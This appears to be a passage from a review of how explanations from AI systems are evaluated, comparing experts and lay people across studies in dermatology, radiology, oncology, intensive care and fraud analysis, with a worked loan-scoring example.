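Direct evidence from AI systems is limited and mixed. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), explanations of an AI teammate's behaviour helped novices but made experts perform worse. The researchers concluded that paying attention to the explanations hurt the experts' performance more than the explanations helped it. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), experienced users also did worse with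 explanations, scoring 114 on average compared with 125 without them, but the comparison used only 38 scores and the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. It counts expertise in AI as well as in the domain, so the conflicting conclusions may partly concern different people.

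The reversal effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that a benefit found in lay people will also occur in professionals, but it is a weak basis for predicting that explanations will harm professionals.

### Four requirements for a realistic test

Recruiting professionals does not by itself make a study informative. Amarasinghe and colleagues set out four requirements for finding out whether an explanation is useful in practice:

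1. **A real task.** Participants do what users will do once the system is in service, and researchers score them by measures that reflect the organisation's goals.
2. **Real data.** The cases come from the setting where the system will run, with all their mess and sometimes thousands of features.
3. **Real users.** Participants do the task in their working lives.
4. **Sound inference.** The study has enough data to detect an effect, conditions that isolate what the explanation adds, and an analysis that takes account of uncertainty.

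The third requirement exists because professionals have the knowledge to understand an explanation and act on it, and because their unaided performance is the baseline the AI has to beat. A skin tool that raised lay people's accuracy from 55% to 70% would be of little interest to a clinic whose dermatologists already reach 80%.

A study can meet that requirement and still fail on another. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthesiologists used recorded data from operations to judge the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with an AI that explained its predictions than on their own, but no condition offered the predictions without explanations, so the experiment could not show whether the explanations helped. The choice of measure can also mislead. Plain accuracy gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy,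 but dermatologists would not. When Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their own test with three fraud analysts, they measured decisions by the money at stake and found that explanations added no benefit beyond the model's score.

Few studies meet all four requirements, and sometimes researchers have little choice. Haas and colleagues had planned an application-grounded evaluation, but their heart-failure system was not yet in service. They describe a circular problem in European medicine, where testing a system in live practice generally requires approval as a medical device, but approval requires evidence that the system is transparent. In the meantime, researchers can conduct interviews about a prototype. These fall short of the test that the argument for experts calls for because they can't show whether an explanation improves decisions, but they do reveal faults that lay participants would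 be unlikely to find.

### What experts notice

The clearest comparison comes from *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 39 people viewed the same slides about a model that classified mushrooms as edible or inedible with 99.97% accuracy. One group was 13 people who knew mushrooms well. The other two were students in Kraków, one group with a background in data analysis and one from the humanities and social sciences. The slides explained the model with charts of how much each feature contributed to a prediction, if-then rules, and counterfactuals. Participants thought aloud as they went through the slides.

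The students suggested many improvements to the slides, such as legends, chart titles, stronger colour contrast and a note on how each kind of chart works. They said little about whether the content was true. Some assumed that competent specialists had helped compile the data, and a few said they would trust the AI over their own knowledge of mushrooms.

All the mushroom experts said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, so a person has to identify the species first. They criticised the dataset for lacking the features needed to do that. Most also offered theories about how the model had reached its answers and how better data might improve it. The model's accuracy did not reveal the problem with the dataset, because the researchers had measured it on records from the same dataset, some of which were artificial. A lay participant who saw a score of 99.97% had no reason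 to ask whether the records resembled wild mushrooms.

However, when a chart clashed with what the experts knew, they often stopped interpreting it and talked about mushroom biology instead. Some did this because they thought the chart was worthless, and others because they couldn't read it. Bobek and colleagues concluded that neither the experts nor the students fully understood how the model worked. The division of labour between the two groups was also not clear-cut, since the experts commented on layout more often than the students did.

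Professionals can also tell when an explanation makes no sense in practice. Haas and colleagues showed their interviewees counterfactuals, which listed changes in blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk. One cardiologist objected that a sodium value of 155 "would be incompatible with life". Another interviewee pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. An interviewee also warned that the suggestion to raise haemoglobin might prompt somebody to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. A lay reader would have taken all of these changes for reasonable advice. Two cardiologists, each with over 40 years' experience, had reviewed the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews, so one or two experts may not be enough to catch such faults.

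Redundancy is another fault that only someone with the relevant knowledge can detect. The same interviewees saw a rule under which two blood values were enough to predict a high risk. Ten of the 15 found it too simple or of little added value. One said, "I already knew that." Twelve gave their top ranking to the chart showing the contributions of all seven blood values.

Domain experts can also identify information that an explanation lacks. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. Nine of the 14 wanted it to use information beyond physiological data, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. Those who worked with children also mentioned parents' concerns. Ten preferred information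 they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, to routine figures such as length of stay. The German cardiologists also asked for trends. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues after the experiment that they wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their organisation's past decisions.

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and researchers have feared that this would destroy clinicians' trust. In the Australian interviews, Rahman and colleagues also showed participants the cases of two patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's leading factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors matched it. For the other, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

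The conflicting explanations mostly did not trouble the clinicians. They said that an alert would send them to examine the patient anyway, and that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion in medicine. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This fits the account of prior knowledge given above, since a person with other evidence can manage with a poor explanation. A lay person who has only the explanation would have more cause to worry. But the tool was right in both cases, so the result does not show how clinicians would respond to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. It also does not show what they would do on a ward rather than in an interview. None of the 14 clinicians had worked with an AI-driven tool of this kind.

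Other professionals have judged explanations more harshly. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, experienced gastroenterologists said that the explanations were not fully ready for the clinic, although the researchers thought they could still be useful to developers. Simkute (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* and found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

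### Who counts as an expert?

The case for testing with experts assumes that researchers can identify them, but researchers often don't say how they do so. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) reviewed machine-learning publications that had involved experts or non-experts. Nearly half (51) gave no explicit criteria for telling the two apart.

Criteria for expertise, where studies give them, vary widely. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), the "experienced" participants had taken at least one year of university courses in entomology. Seven of the 13 mushroom experts were amateurs, though most of the 13 held official Polish certificates in identifying mushrooms. Haas and colleagues interviewed cardiologists whose experience ranged from one to 43 years.

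These differences can affect the results. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ratings of one type of explanation differed between two medical specialties, and between clinicians with more than ten years' experience and those with less. Two of the Australian clinicians thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. One cardiologist who had seen the two-value rule said it would be useful outside their own specialty, and another could imagine it in a letter to a general practitioner. An explanation that tells a specialist nothing new may be what a generalist needs, so testing with one group cannot replace testing with the other.

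Age also makes studies of experts harder to interpret. Simkute describes a growing gap between new professionals, who know a lot about AI but have little experience in their field, and older ones, who have the experience but know little about AI. If a study finds that senior doctors ignore explanations, the cause could be their medical knowledge or their unfamiliarity with the software.

The vagueness of the label "domain expert" is a reason to describe participants better, but not to replace them with lay people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that studies report participants' expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately. Researchers can describe domain expertise by stating participants' education, role, years of experience and certificates. The survey also recommends repeating studies with different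 groups, which would show how much these details matter.

Role and years of experience are easy to record but only indirectly related to skill. A doctor may have 20 years' experience but see a suspicious mole only twice a month. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of data-science work, measures expertise in more detail. For each of seven skills, participants report their years of experience, how often they use the skill without AI, how confident they are in it, and how often they use AI for it. Averaging the 28 answers gives a score that separates regular practice from seniority, but all the answers are self-reports, and confidence is a poor measure of ability. Some of the students in the mushroom study also claimed a very high level of knowledge, and the researchers chose not to take this at face value.

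A short test before the experiment would be better evidence. Each participant could diagnose a set of moles without the AI, and the researchers could compare the answers with biopsy results. Studies that record a decision before showing the AI's advice already collect most of the data needed. Researchers could then report, for instance, that a heat map helped doctors who had missed a third of the melanomas unaided but did nothing for those who had missed almost none. That would be far more useful to a hospital than an average for "clinicians".

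## The case for choosing participants by the claim being tested

A third view is that researchers should first say what they think an explanation does, and then recruit the people that claim is about, whether they are lay people or experts. This view starts from the rule, quoted earlier, that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare breaking this rule to claiming that a system is reliable but reporting only its accuracy. They expect a paper about a particular application to include a test in that application or on a closely related task. If a paper only improves a model by some formal definition of interpretability, they think a test by formula is enough.

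The rule concerns kinds of test, but it extends easily to participants, because most claims about explanations involve a person. The claim that an explanation helps is incomplete until we specify whom it helps and with what. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular heartbeat, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health.

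### One loan system, four claims

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Several groups might want the scores explained, for different reasons. In a credit-approval example in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), data scientists get general rules that describe approvals, loan officers get examples of typical approved customers, and customers get the factors that would change their own result. The bank could make at least four claims about its explanations, and each needs a different study.

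| Claim | Participants | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants understand a refusal | People who apply for such loans | Read a refusal, then say what counted against the applicant and what would have changed the result | Share of answers that agree with how the model works |
| Loan officers catch more of the model's errors | Loan officers | Decide on past applications, with the score alone or with the score and an explanation | Share of wrong scores overruled, and share of correct scores overruled |
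| Developers find a fault | Data scientists who build such models | Inspect several models, some of which have a planted fault | Share of models correctly judged faulty or sound |
| One format is easier to read than another | Members of the public, if the claim is about general readers | Answer the same questions from the same information in two formats | Correct answers and time taken |

A study of applicants has to look for false beliefs as well as gaps in understanding. Someone who reads that card debt lowered her score may conclude that paying it off guarantees a loan. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examined such misreadings, in which lay people take an explanation to cover more than it does. It used data on credit secured against a home but presented the task as a request for a higher credit-card limit, because that was more familiar to participants. This made the task easier to imagine,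 but a bank checking whether people understand a refused home loan would still have to ask people who apply for one.

The study of loan officers needs a comparison group that sees only the score. It also has to measure underreliance, because an explanation that made officers suspicious of every score would help them catch many errors and still be useless. The bank knows who repaid only among applicants it lent to, so it can't check officers' decisions on applicants it refused, and the test provides little evidence about those decisions.

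When a study tests whether explanations help developers find faults, researchers can create the faults themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues describe a test in which data scientists use explanations to pick out image models that rely on a misleading clue, such as the presence of a player when the model is supposed to detect a tennis racket. The researchers know which models have the fault because they controlled the training data. A bank could train some of its models on data in which it had replaced missing incomes with the average income. Participants with experience in machine learning might spot that fault without knowing much about lending. If the fault were a debt figure that no real borrower could have, a credit specialist might be the better participant. The claim that explanations help developers find faults is therefore too vague to determine whom to recruit.

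Claims about format are harder to test than they look, because it's easy to change the content along with the format. In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who saw feature-based explanations and those who saw counterfactuals differed significantly in how well they understood the explanations. They did not differ in how well they understood the loan attributes, so the explanations themselves probably made the difference. However, a counterfactual contains different information from a list of feature scores. To test format alone, the bank would have to present the same scores in two formats, such as a bar chart and a sentence.

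### Which qualities matter for which use

The claim also affects what researchers should measure. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked two groups how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for different uses of AI.

The first group was 35 experts in explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each considered one of five applications: investment advice, loan decisions, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. They rated the 12 qualities from 1 to 5 for up to six uses: improving the model, assessing what it can do, supporting a decision, adjusting the system's behaviour, learning about the domain and auditing the model. The second group was 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. They considered only the investment adviser and skipped model improvement, a task few of them would have done. Before rating,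 they learned what the qualities meant from examples about film recommendations.

Across all uses, the combined groups rated faithfulness highest (4.31), followed closely by openness about the explanation's own limits (4.27) and about the AI's uncertainty (4.20). But priorities changed with the use. For auditing, faithfulness was well ahead at 4.66. For assessing what the AI could do, it scored 4.10, slightly below ease of understanding at 4.24. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the AI uses, scored 4.28 for auditing but only 3.34 for supporting a decision.

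This suggests that the bank's test with loan officers should check whether they can tell when a score is uncertain. Asking them to predict the model's output would not measure this. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain, which costs only slightly more to run than a prediction test.

The two groups disagreed about some qualities. For supporting a decision, the experts rated the ability to ask the system follow-up questions 4.29, while the crowd workers rated it 3.81. For assessing the AI, the crowd workers rated explanations tailored to their own needs 4.28, while the experts rated them 3.63. The researchers who design explanations may therefore misjudge what users want.

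Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these opinions come from small samples and concern imagined tasks. The survey also found that the type of application made no significant difference to the experts' ratings. This doesn't show that loan officers and doctors need the same things, because each application had only about seven experts, who were recruited for their knowledge of explainable AI rather than of lending or medicine.

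### Testing in stages

Running a separate study with the right people for every claim and every explanation method would be very expensive. Some researchers therefore use cheap tests to narrow the options before they approach professionals. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe how their group at Carnegie Mellon University does this. They first define a concrete use with people who know the field, then choose the methods to test, along with alternatives that involve no explanation. They evaluate the methods in up to four stages of increasing cost. These are Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels plus a stage with simulated users, which falls between tests by formula and tests with people.

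Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe the simulation in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The bank would take past applications, attach to each one the score and explanation an officer would see, and train a second model to predict from this material whether the borrower repaid. If the second model predicts better with one kind of explanation than with another, that kind contains more information useful for the decision. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend the method to inform studies with people, not to replace them, because the simulated user has none of the biases that affect human decisions.

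The group also used a simplified task to study how conference organisers match submitted papers to reviewers. Stand-in participants chose which of several articles best fitted a summary, with help from a model. Those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score, though most thought the highlights helped. The group then tried a method designed for the task, which highlights similar passages in the two documents. It beat both the popular methods and the score alone. The group had found a promising method without taking up any organiser's time, and planned to test it in a more realistic setting.

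### What the cheap test has to get right

Staged testing depends on the lay test ranking the methods roughly as the expert test would. The rankings need not match exactly, but the method that works best for experts has to pass the first stage. The invented figures below show what can go wrong. The bank first asks lay people to predict the model's output with each of four explanations, and plans to test the best two with loan officers. The last column shows what the bank would have found by testing all four with officers.

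| Explanation | Model outputs that lay people predict correctly | Model errors that loan officers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of feature scores | 82% | 41% |
| Short rule | 78% | 38% |
| Counterfactual | 70% | 44% |
| Similar past loans, with repayment records | 61% | 58% |
| None | 60% | 40% |

The bank keeps the chart and the rule but drops the past loans after the first stage, even though they are its best method and would have helped officers a great deal. Lay people had little use for the past loans because the records show how borrowers behaved, not how the model scores applications. An officer, however, can see that several similar borrowers defaulted and question a high score. With only the chart and the rule, officers catch about as many errors as they do without any explanation, and the bank wrongly concludes that explanations in general don't help them.

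How often this happens in practice is uncertain. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that results on artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's decision, did not predict results on actual decision-making tasks. The evidence for simulated users is better. When Chen, Johnson and colleagues found a large gap between two explanations in simulation, they found a similar gap among people. But none of their three tasks was a professional decision about a case. The tasks were predicting a model's output, predicting how it would respond to a change, and spotting a fault in its training data.

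Martin, Chen and colleagues applied the simulation to such a decision in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023). Their results generally agreed with those of the earlier study of fraud analysts by Amarasinghe and colleagues, since neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This supports staging only weakly, because the comparison had limited statistical power and two null results don't show that the simulation would have found the best method if there had been one.

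Formulas have been worse at predicting what people think of explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its input features, using 3,735 case reviews from 37 analysts, including fraud professionals. Better scores on the standard formulas were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to follow, were associated with lower confidence. No version improved the accuracy of decisions, so the study could not test whether a formula would identify the version that improves decisions most. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) similarly found only weak links between automated scores and people's ratings of counterfactuals, and combining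 several scores did not reliably help.

These results count against using only technical checks to evaluate a new counterfactual algorithm. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, suggest that such checks would be enough because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly on people. But if the technical scores hardly track people's judgements, a new algorithm could pass the checks and still produce counterfactuals that people find poor. Sokol and Vogt also recommend testing the parts of an explanation system separately, with formulas for the algorithm and user studies for the way it presents its output, which is a sensible way to match tests to claims.

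Researchers should test this assumption. Chen, Li and colleagues say that researchers must show a direct link between an easy-to-run measure and the intended use before relying on that measure to rule out methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They call for "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers check automated metrics against how well people perform a specific task. Researchers would then treat "short explanations are better" as a hypothesis to test for each task, since it may hold for loan officers but not for auditors.

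The bank could test several explanations on its officers once, see which formula best predicted their performance, and use that formula to screen later explanations for the same task. But it would have to run the expensive officer study before it could trust the formula. That is worthwhile if it expects to compare dozens of methods, but not if it has only four. With four, it could instead test the two highest-scoring methods on the officers along with one low-scoring method, preferably one that works quite differently from the other two. In the invented example, that would probably have kept the past-loans method from being screened out.

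### Reporting what participants know

Readers can judge whether participants fit a claim only if researchers describe those participants properly. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that only 12 of the 41 papers it reviewed had tested a system on the domain experts it was meant for. This is partly why the survey proposes, as mentioned earlier, that studies report expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately.

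They separate the three kinds of expertise because each seems to affect what people want. Domain experts can often decide from the raw data, so they rely less on explanations of single predictions and care more about how the model works overall. People skilled in data analysis want control over each step of the analysis. AI experts ask how the model performed in training and testing. If a paper calls both loan officers and developers "experts", readers can't tell which of the bank's claims it supports.

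Ziadeh and Knoche inferred many of these differences by comparing studies that also used different tasks, so the patterns are tentative. They recommend that researchers describe the task in similar detail, including the number of variables in the data. Few of the studies they reviewed did this.

### When a paper names no user, or an explanation has two audiences

One objection to choosing participants by the claim is that many papers don't make a clear enough claim. If a paper offers a new kind of heat map and names no user, there is no basis for deciding whom to recruit. Liao and colleagues note that researchers who develop explanation methods often don't say what the methods are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method and only 11%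 included a user study.

Some of these papers don't need participants, because researchers who claim only that a method describes a model faithfully can test that claim without people. The rule still limits what they may conclude, because a faithful heat map may be no use to a radiologist. If they also claim that the method helps people, they have to say which people. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask authors to state what they are explaining and to whom.

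A more serious weakness is that researchers can satisfy the rule by making a smaller claim. A bank that cannot recruit loan officers could claim only that members of the public find its chart readable, and test the chart on them. That study would follow the rule, but nobody would know whether the chart helps loan officers. The rule prevents researchers from claiming too much, but the people who fund, review or buy the work have to push them to test what matters.

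Another objection is that a single explanation may have to serve two audiences. A loan officer may use it to decide on an application and then pass it on to the applicant. Doctors do the same with patients. One questionnaire that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected asks clinicians whether an explanation would help them justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Passing explanations on is often hard. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% reported difficulty explaining results to end users.

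This objection shows that researchers sometimes need both groups, which is compatible with choosing participants by the claim. The bank claims that the explanation helps the officer decide and that the applicant ends up understanding the decision. If the applicant receives the same chart as the officer, the bank has to test the chart on both. If the officer explains the refusal in her own words, the applicant never needs to read the chart, and the bank should test the conversation instead. In that test, officers would read the chart, and researchers should ask them what would have changed the result. The officers would then talk to applicants, and researchers would ask the applicants the same question. Without the officers' answers, researchers could not tell whether an applicant's wrong answer came from an officer who misread the chart or from an applicant who misunderstood the officer.

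## Do explanations affect experts and lay people in the same way?

Testing in stages works only if the explanations that help lay people also tend to help professionals. The direct way to check is to give both groups the same explanations and compare the effects on each group, not just how well each group performs. Dermatologists will diagnose more moles correctly than members of the public with or without a heat map, but the heat map might raise both groups' accuracy by three points, or raise one group's by three and lower the other's by three. Few studies have made this comparison, and most of those compared doctors with other doctors.

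### A skin classifier in the hands of the public and of physicians

The largest study to include both the public and professionals is by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten. They randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar cases or written reasons from GPT-4V. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's answer from the start.

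Lay people judged 69.7% of the moles correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

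Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Subtracting the first row from the last gives the explanation effect of the written reasons, which was a gain of 4.8 points when the AI was right and a loss of 6.5 when it was wrong. The extra loss was barely statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues put it at 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). They found no significant difference between the displays in overall accuracy.

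Over all 12 photographs, lay people did 2.9 points better with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but that figure depends on the AI being right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the advantage would disappear at about 58% accuracy, and below that lay people would do worse with written reasons than without them.

The written reasons persuaded lay people even when they were poor. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people trusted written reasons more than heat maps or similar cases, and the difference was most noticeable among explanations that the dermatologists had rated low. GPT-4V rarely invented signs that weren't in the photograph, but more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that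 looks irregular, for a melanoma, and the written reasons cited the mismatch between its two halves. A lay reader could confirm the mismatch in the photograph and become more certain of the wrong answer.

The other participants were 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy with any display. The gain was smallest with written reasons, at 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone.

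Accounts of the published paper present this as a contrast between experts and lay people. According to Zewe, clinicians did best when given only a prediction and were not misled by the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, repeats the lay figures, rounded, and calls expertise a "firewall". Xu attributes the contrast to physicians' prior knowledge, as supporters of expert testing do.

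The physicians' results support this less than they seem to, though it may well be true. The 8.1-point gap between written reasons and the prediction alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). Its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so the ranking of the displays could easily be due to chance.

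### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

The finding that physicians withstood bad advice has a different problem, which is that they may have had little accuracy to lose. Bad advice can lower people's accuracy only on cases that they would otherwise have got right. Lay people started at 69.7% and physicians at 11.5%. If physicians did about as well on the photographs that the AI got wrong as on the others, they could have lost at most about 11.5 points, which is less than the 14.6 points that lay people lost with the prediction alone.

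The finding depends on too few decisions to show whether written reasons mislead physicians more than heat maps do. In a rough calculation, each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, for a total of about 380. At their unaided accuracy, the physicians would have known the right diagnosis in about 44 of those cases. Only about half of the physicians gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could observe how a physician with the right answer responded to wrong advice in only about 22 cases, or five or six for each display. The same calculation for lay people gives more than 100 cases for each display.

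Accuracy also doesn't capture deference when a participant switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for ringworm. The AI says it is atopic dermatitis, and she changes her answer to match. The AI has influenced her, but both answers were wrong, so her accuracy hasn't changed. This could happen often on a task where most first answers are wrong. Researchers can detect it by counting how often participants adopt the AI's wrong answer, whatever their first answer was.

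Physicians' resistance also seemed to weaken when they saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. With about 19 physicians per group, that is a difference of three or four people. Lay people showed a smaller average rise of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment. If the effect among physicians is real, a clinic that shows the AI's label and reasons as soon as the photograph opens would lose some of the protection expertise is supposed to provide.

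### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues do not consider their two main studies directly comparable. To compare people with different amounts of training on one task, they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13). Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more often deferential, by a similar amount.

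The definition of "deferential" makes even this result hard to interpret. A student who ignores the AI but can't diagnose any of the two or three diseases it got wrong still counts as deferential. Students know less about skin disease than physicians do, so some of the seven points may reflect their lack of knowledge rather than their trust in the AI. The same flaw affects the paper's finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI, because people who know less are more likely to meet the definition whatever they think of the AI's advice.

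Medical students are also not lay people. The comparison suggests that, among people with some medical training, those with more of it defer less, but it can't show how lay people would have done on the physicians' task or how physicians would have done on the mole task. Only a study that gave both tasks to both groups could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

Evidence from dermatologists also suggests that experts can benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that a dermatologist classifies correctly. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists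 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The average gain of 2.8 points is almost the same as the 2.9 points that lay people gained from written reasons in the study by Xu and colleagues, but this is probably a coincidence, since the images, the AI and the explanations were all different. Still, the result shows that explanations can improve the decisions of highly trained people on a task they know well. The primary care physicians may have gained little from explanations because they found the diagnoses hard or because they were generalists, rather than because they were experts.

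### Specialists compared with other doctors

Most research on expertise and medical AI compares doctors with more training in a specialty to doctors with less. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. In nine studies, AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts by about the same amount. In six it helped non-experts more, and in two it helped experts more.

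This tally offers some support for the idea that results transfer between groups. However, the review admitted only studies of healthcare professionals with relevant clinical knowledge, so its "non-experts" are mostly clinicians with less experience or training. The gap in expertise between a resident and a consultant is much smaller than the gap between either of them and a member of the public. The tally also covers AI assistance in general rather than explanations specifically, and two groups could gain equally from a prediction yet respond differently to a heat map. Finally, a study that finds no difference between groups may have been too small to detect one.

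Of the 13 studies of explanations in the review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. Few of the studies reported how expertise changed the effect, and their results were mixed. In one, experts benefited from explanations when the AI's confidence in its recommendation was low, but non-experts did not. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice, as Xu and colleagues would expect.

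An experiment with chest X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to isolating what an explanation does for each group. It included 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it. Every participant reviewed eight patients, each with a suggested diagnosis. For half of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that the suggestion was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

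The arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). Only the first gain is statistically significant, and the paper's title reflects this, but that doesn't show that the arrows helped one group more than the other. The gains differ by only 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points implied by the published p-values. The results are therefore compatible with equal gains, and even with a somewhat larger gain for radiologists. Gaube and colleagues did not test the difference in their main statistical models, and they acknowledge that they recruited too few people to be sure of detecting small effects.

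The radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, their accuracy was about 94.6%. On the hardest case, where they had more to gain, the arrows seemed to help them considerably more than on the others. The primary care physicians had the opposite problem, because their accuracy was too low to fall much further. In both studies, a group's starting accuracy limited how large an effect researchers could see. That alone could produce a difference between groups, even if everyone used the explanation in the same way.

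All the advice in the X-ray experiment was correct, and participants scored a point by agreeing with it. Arrows that only made the advice more persuasive would therefore have raised scores just as much as arrows that helped doctors judge it. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject incorrect advice. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so they were not a real model's explanation. The experiment is good evidence about how doctors respond to arrows that point to the right place on an image, but it can't show how either group would respond to arrows that point to the wrong place.

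### When specialists follow the wrong advice

A study of lung cancer did include wrong advice, and the specialists did not resist it. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, asked ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors (residents or general oncologists) to predict whether immunotherapy would control a patient's disease. Each doctor assessed ten real patients, first from their records and then with a model's prediction and charts of the features behind it.

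With the model, both groups identified more of the patients who would benefit. Specialists went from 68% to 83%, and non-specialists from 77% to 90%. But when the model was wrong, specialists followed it 72.2% of the time and non-specialists 63.6%. In the skin study, by contrast, physicians with more expertise seemed to defer less.

The difference of almost nine points may be due to chance. Each group made only 100 assessments, and the model was wrong in only some of them. The doctors also never saw the prediction without the charts, so we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to the difference. Still, being a specialist does not guarantee that someone will catch a model's errors.

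The difficulty of the task may be part of the reason. Without the model, the 20 doctors were right in only 57% of cases, and the two groups did not differ significantly. A dermatologist looking at a mole usually has a well-founded opinion to compare with the AI's. If lung cancer specialists can't forecast a patient's response much better than general oncologists can, they have no such opinion, and checking the model against their own judgement helps them little. On this view, people resist bad advice when they know something relevant to the case, and a professional title is only a rough guide to whether they do.

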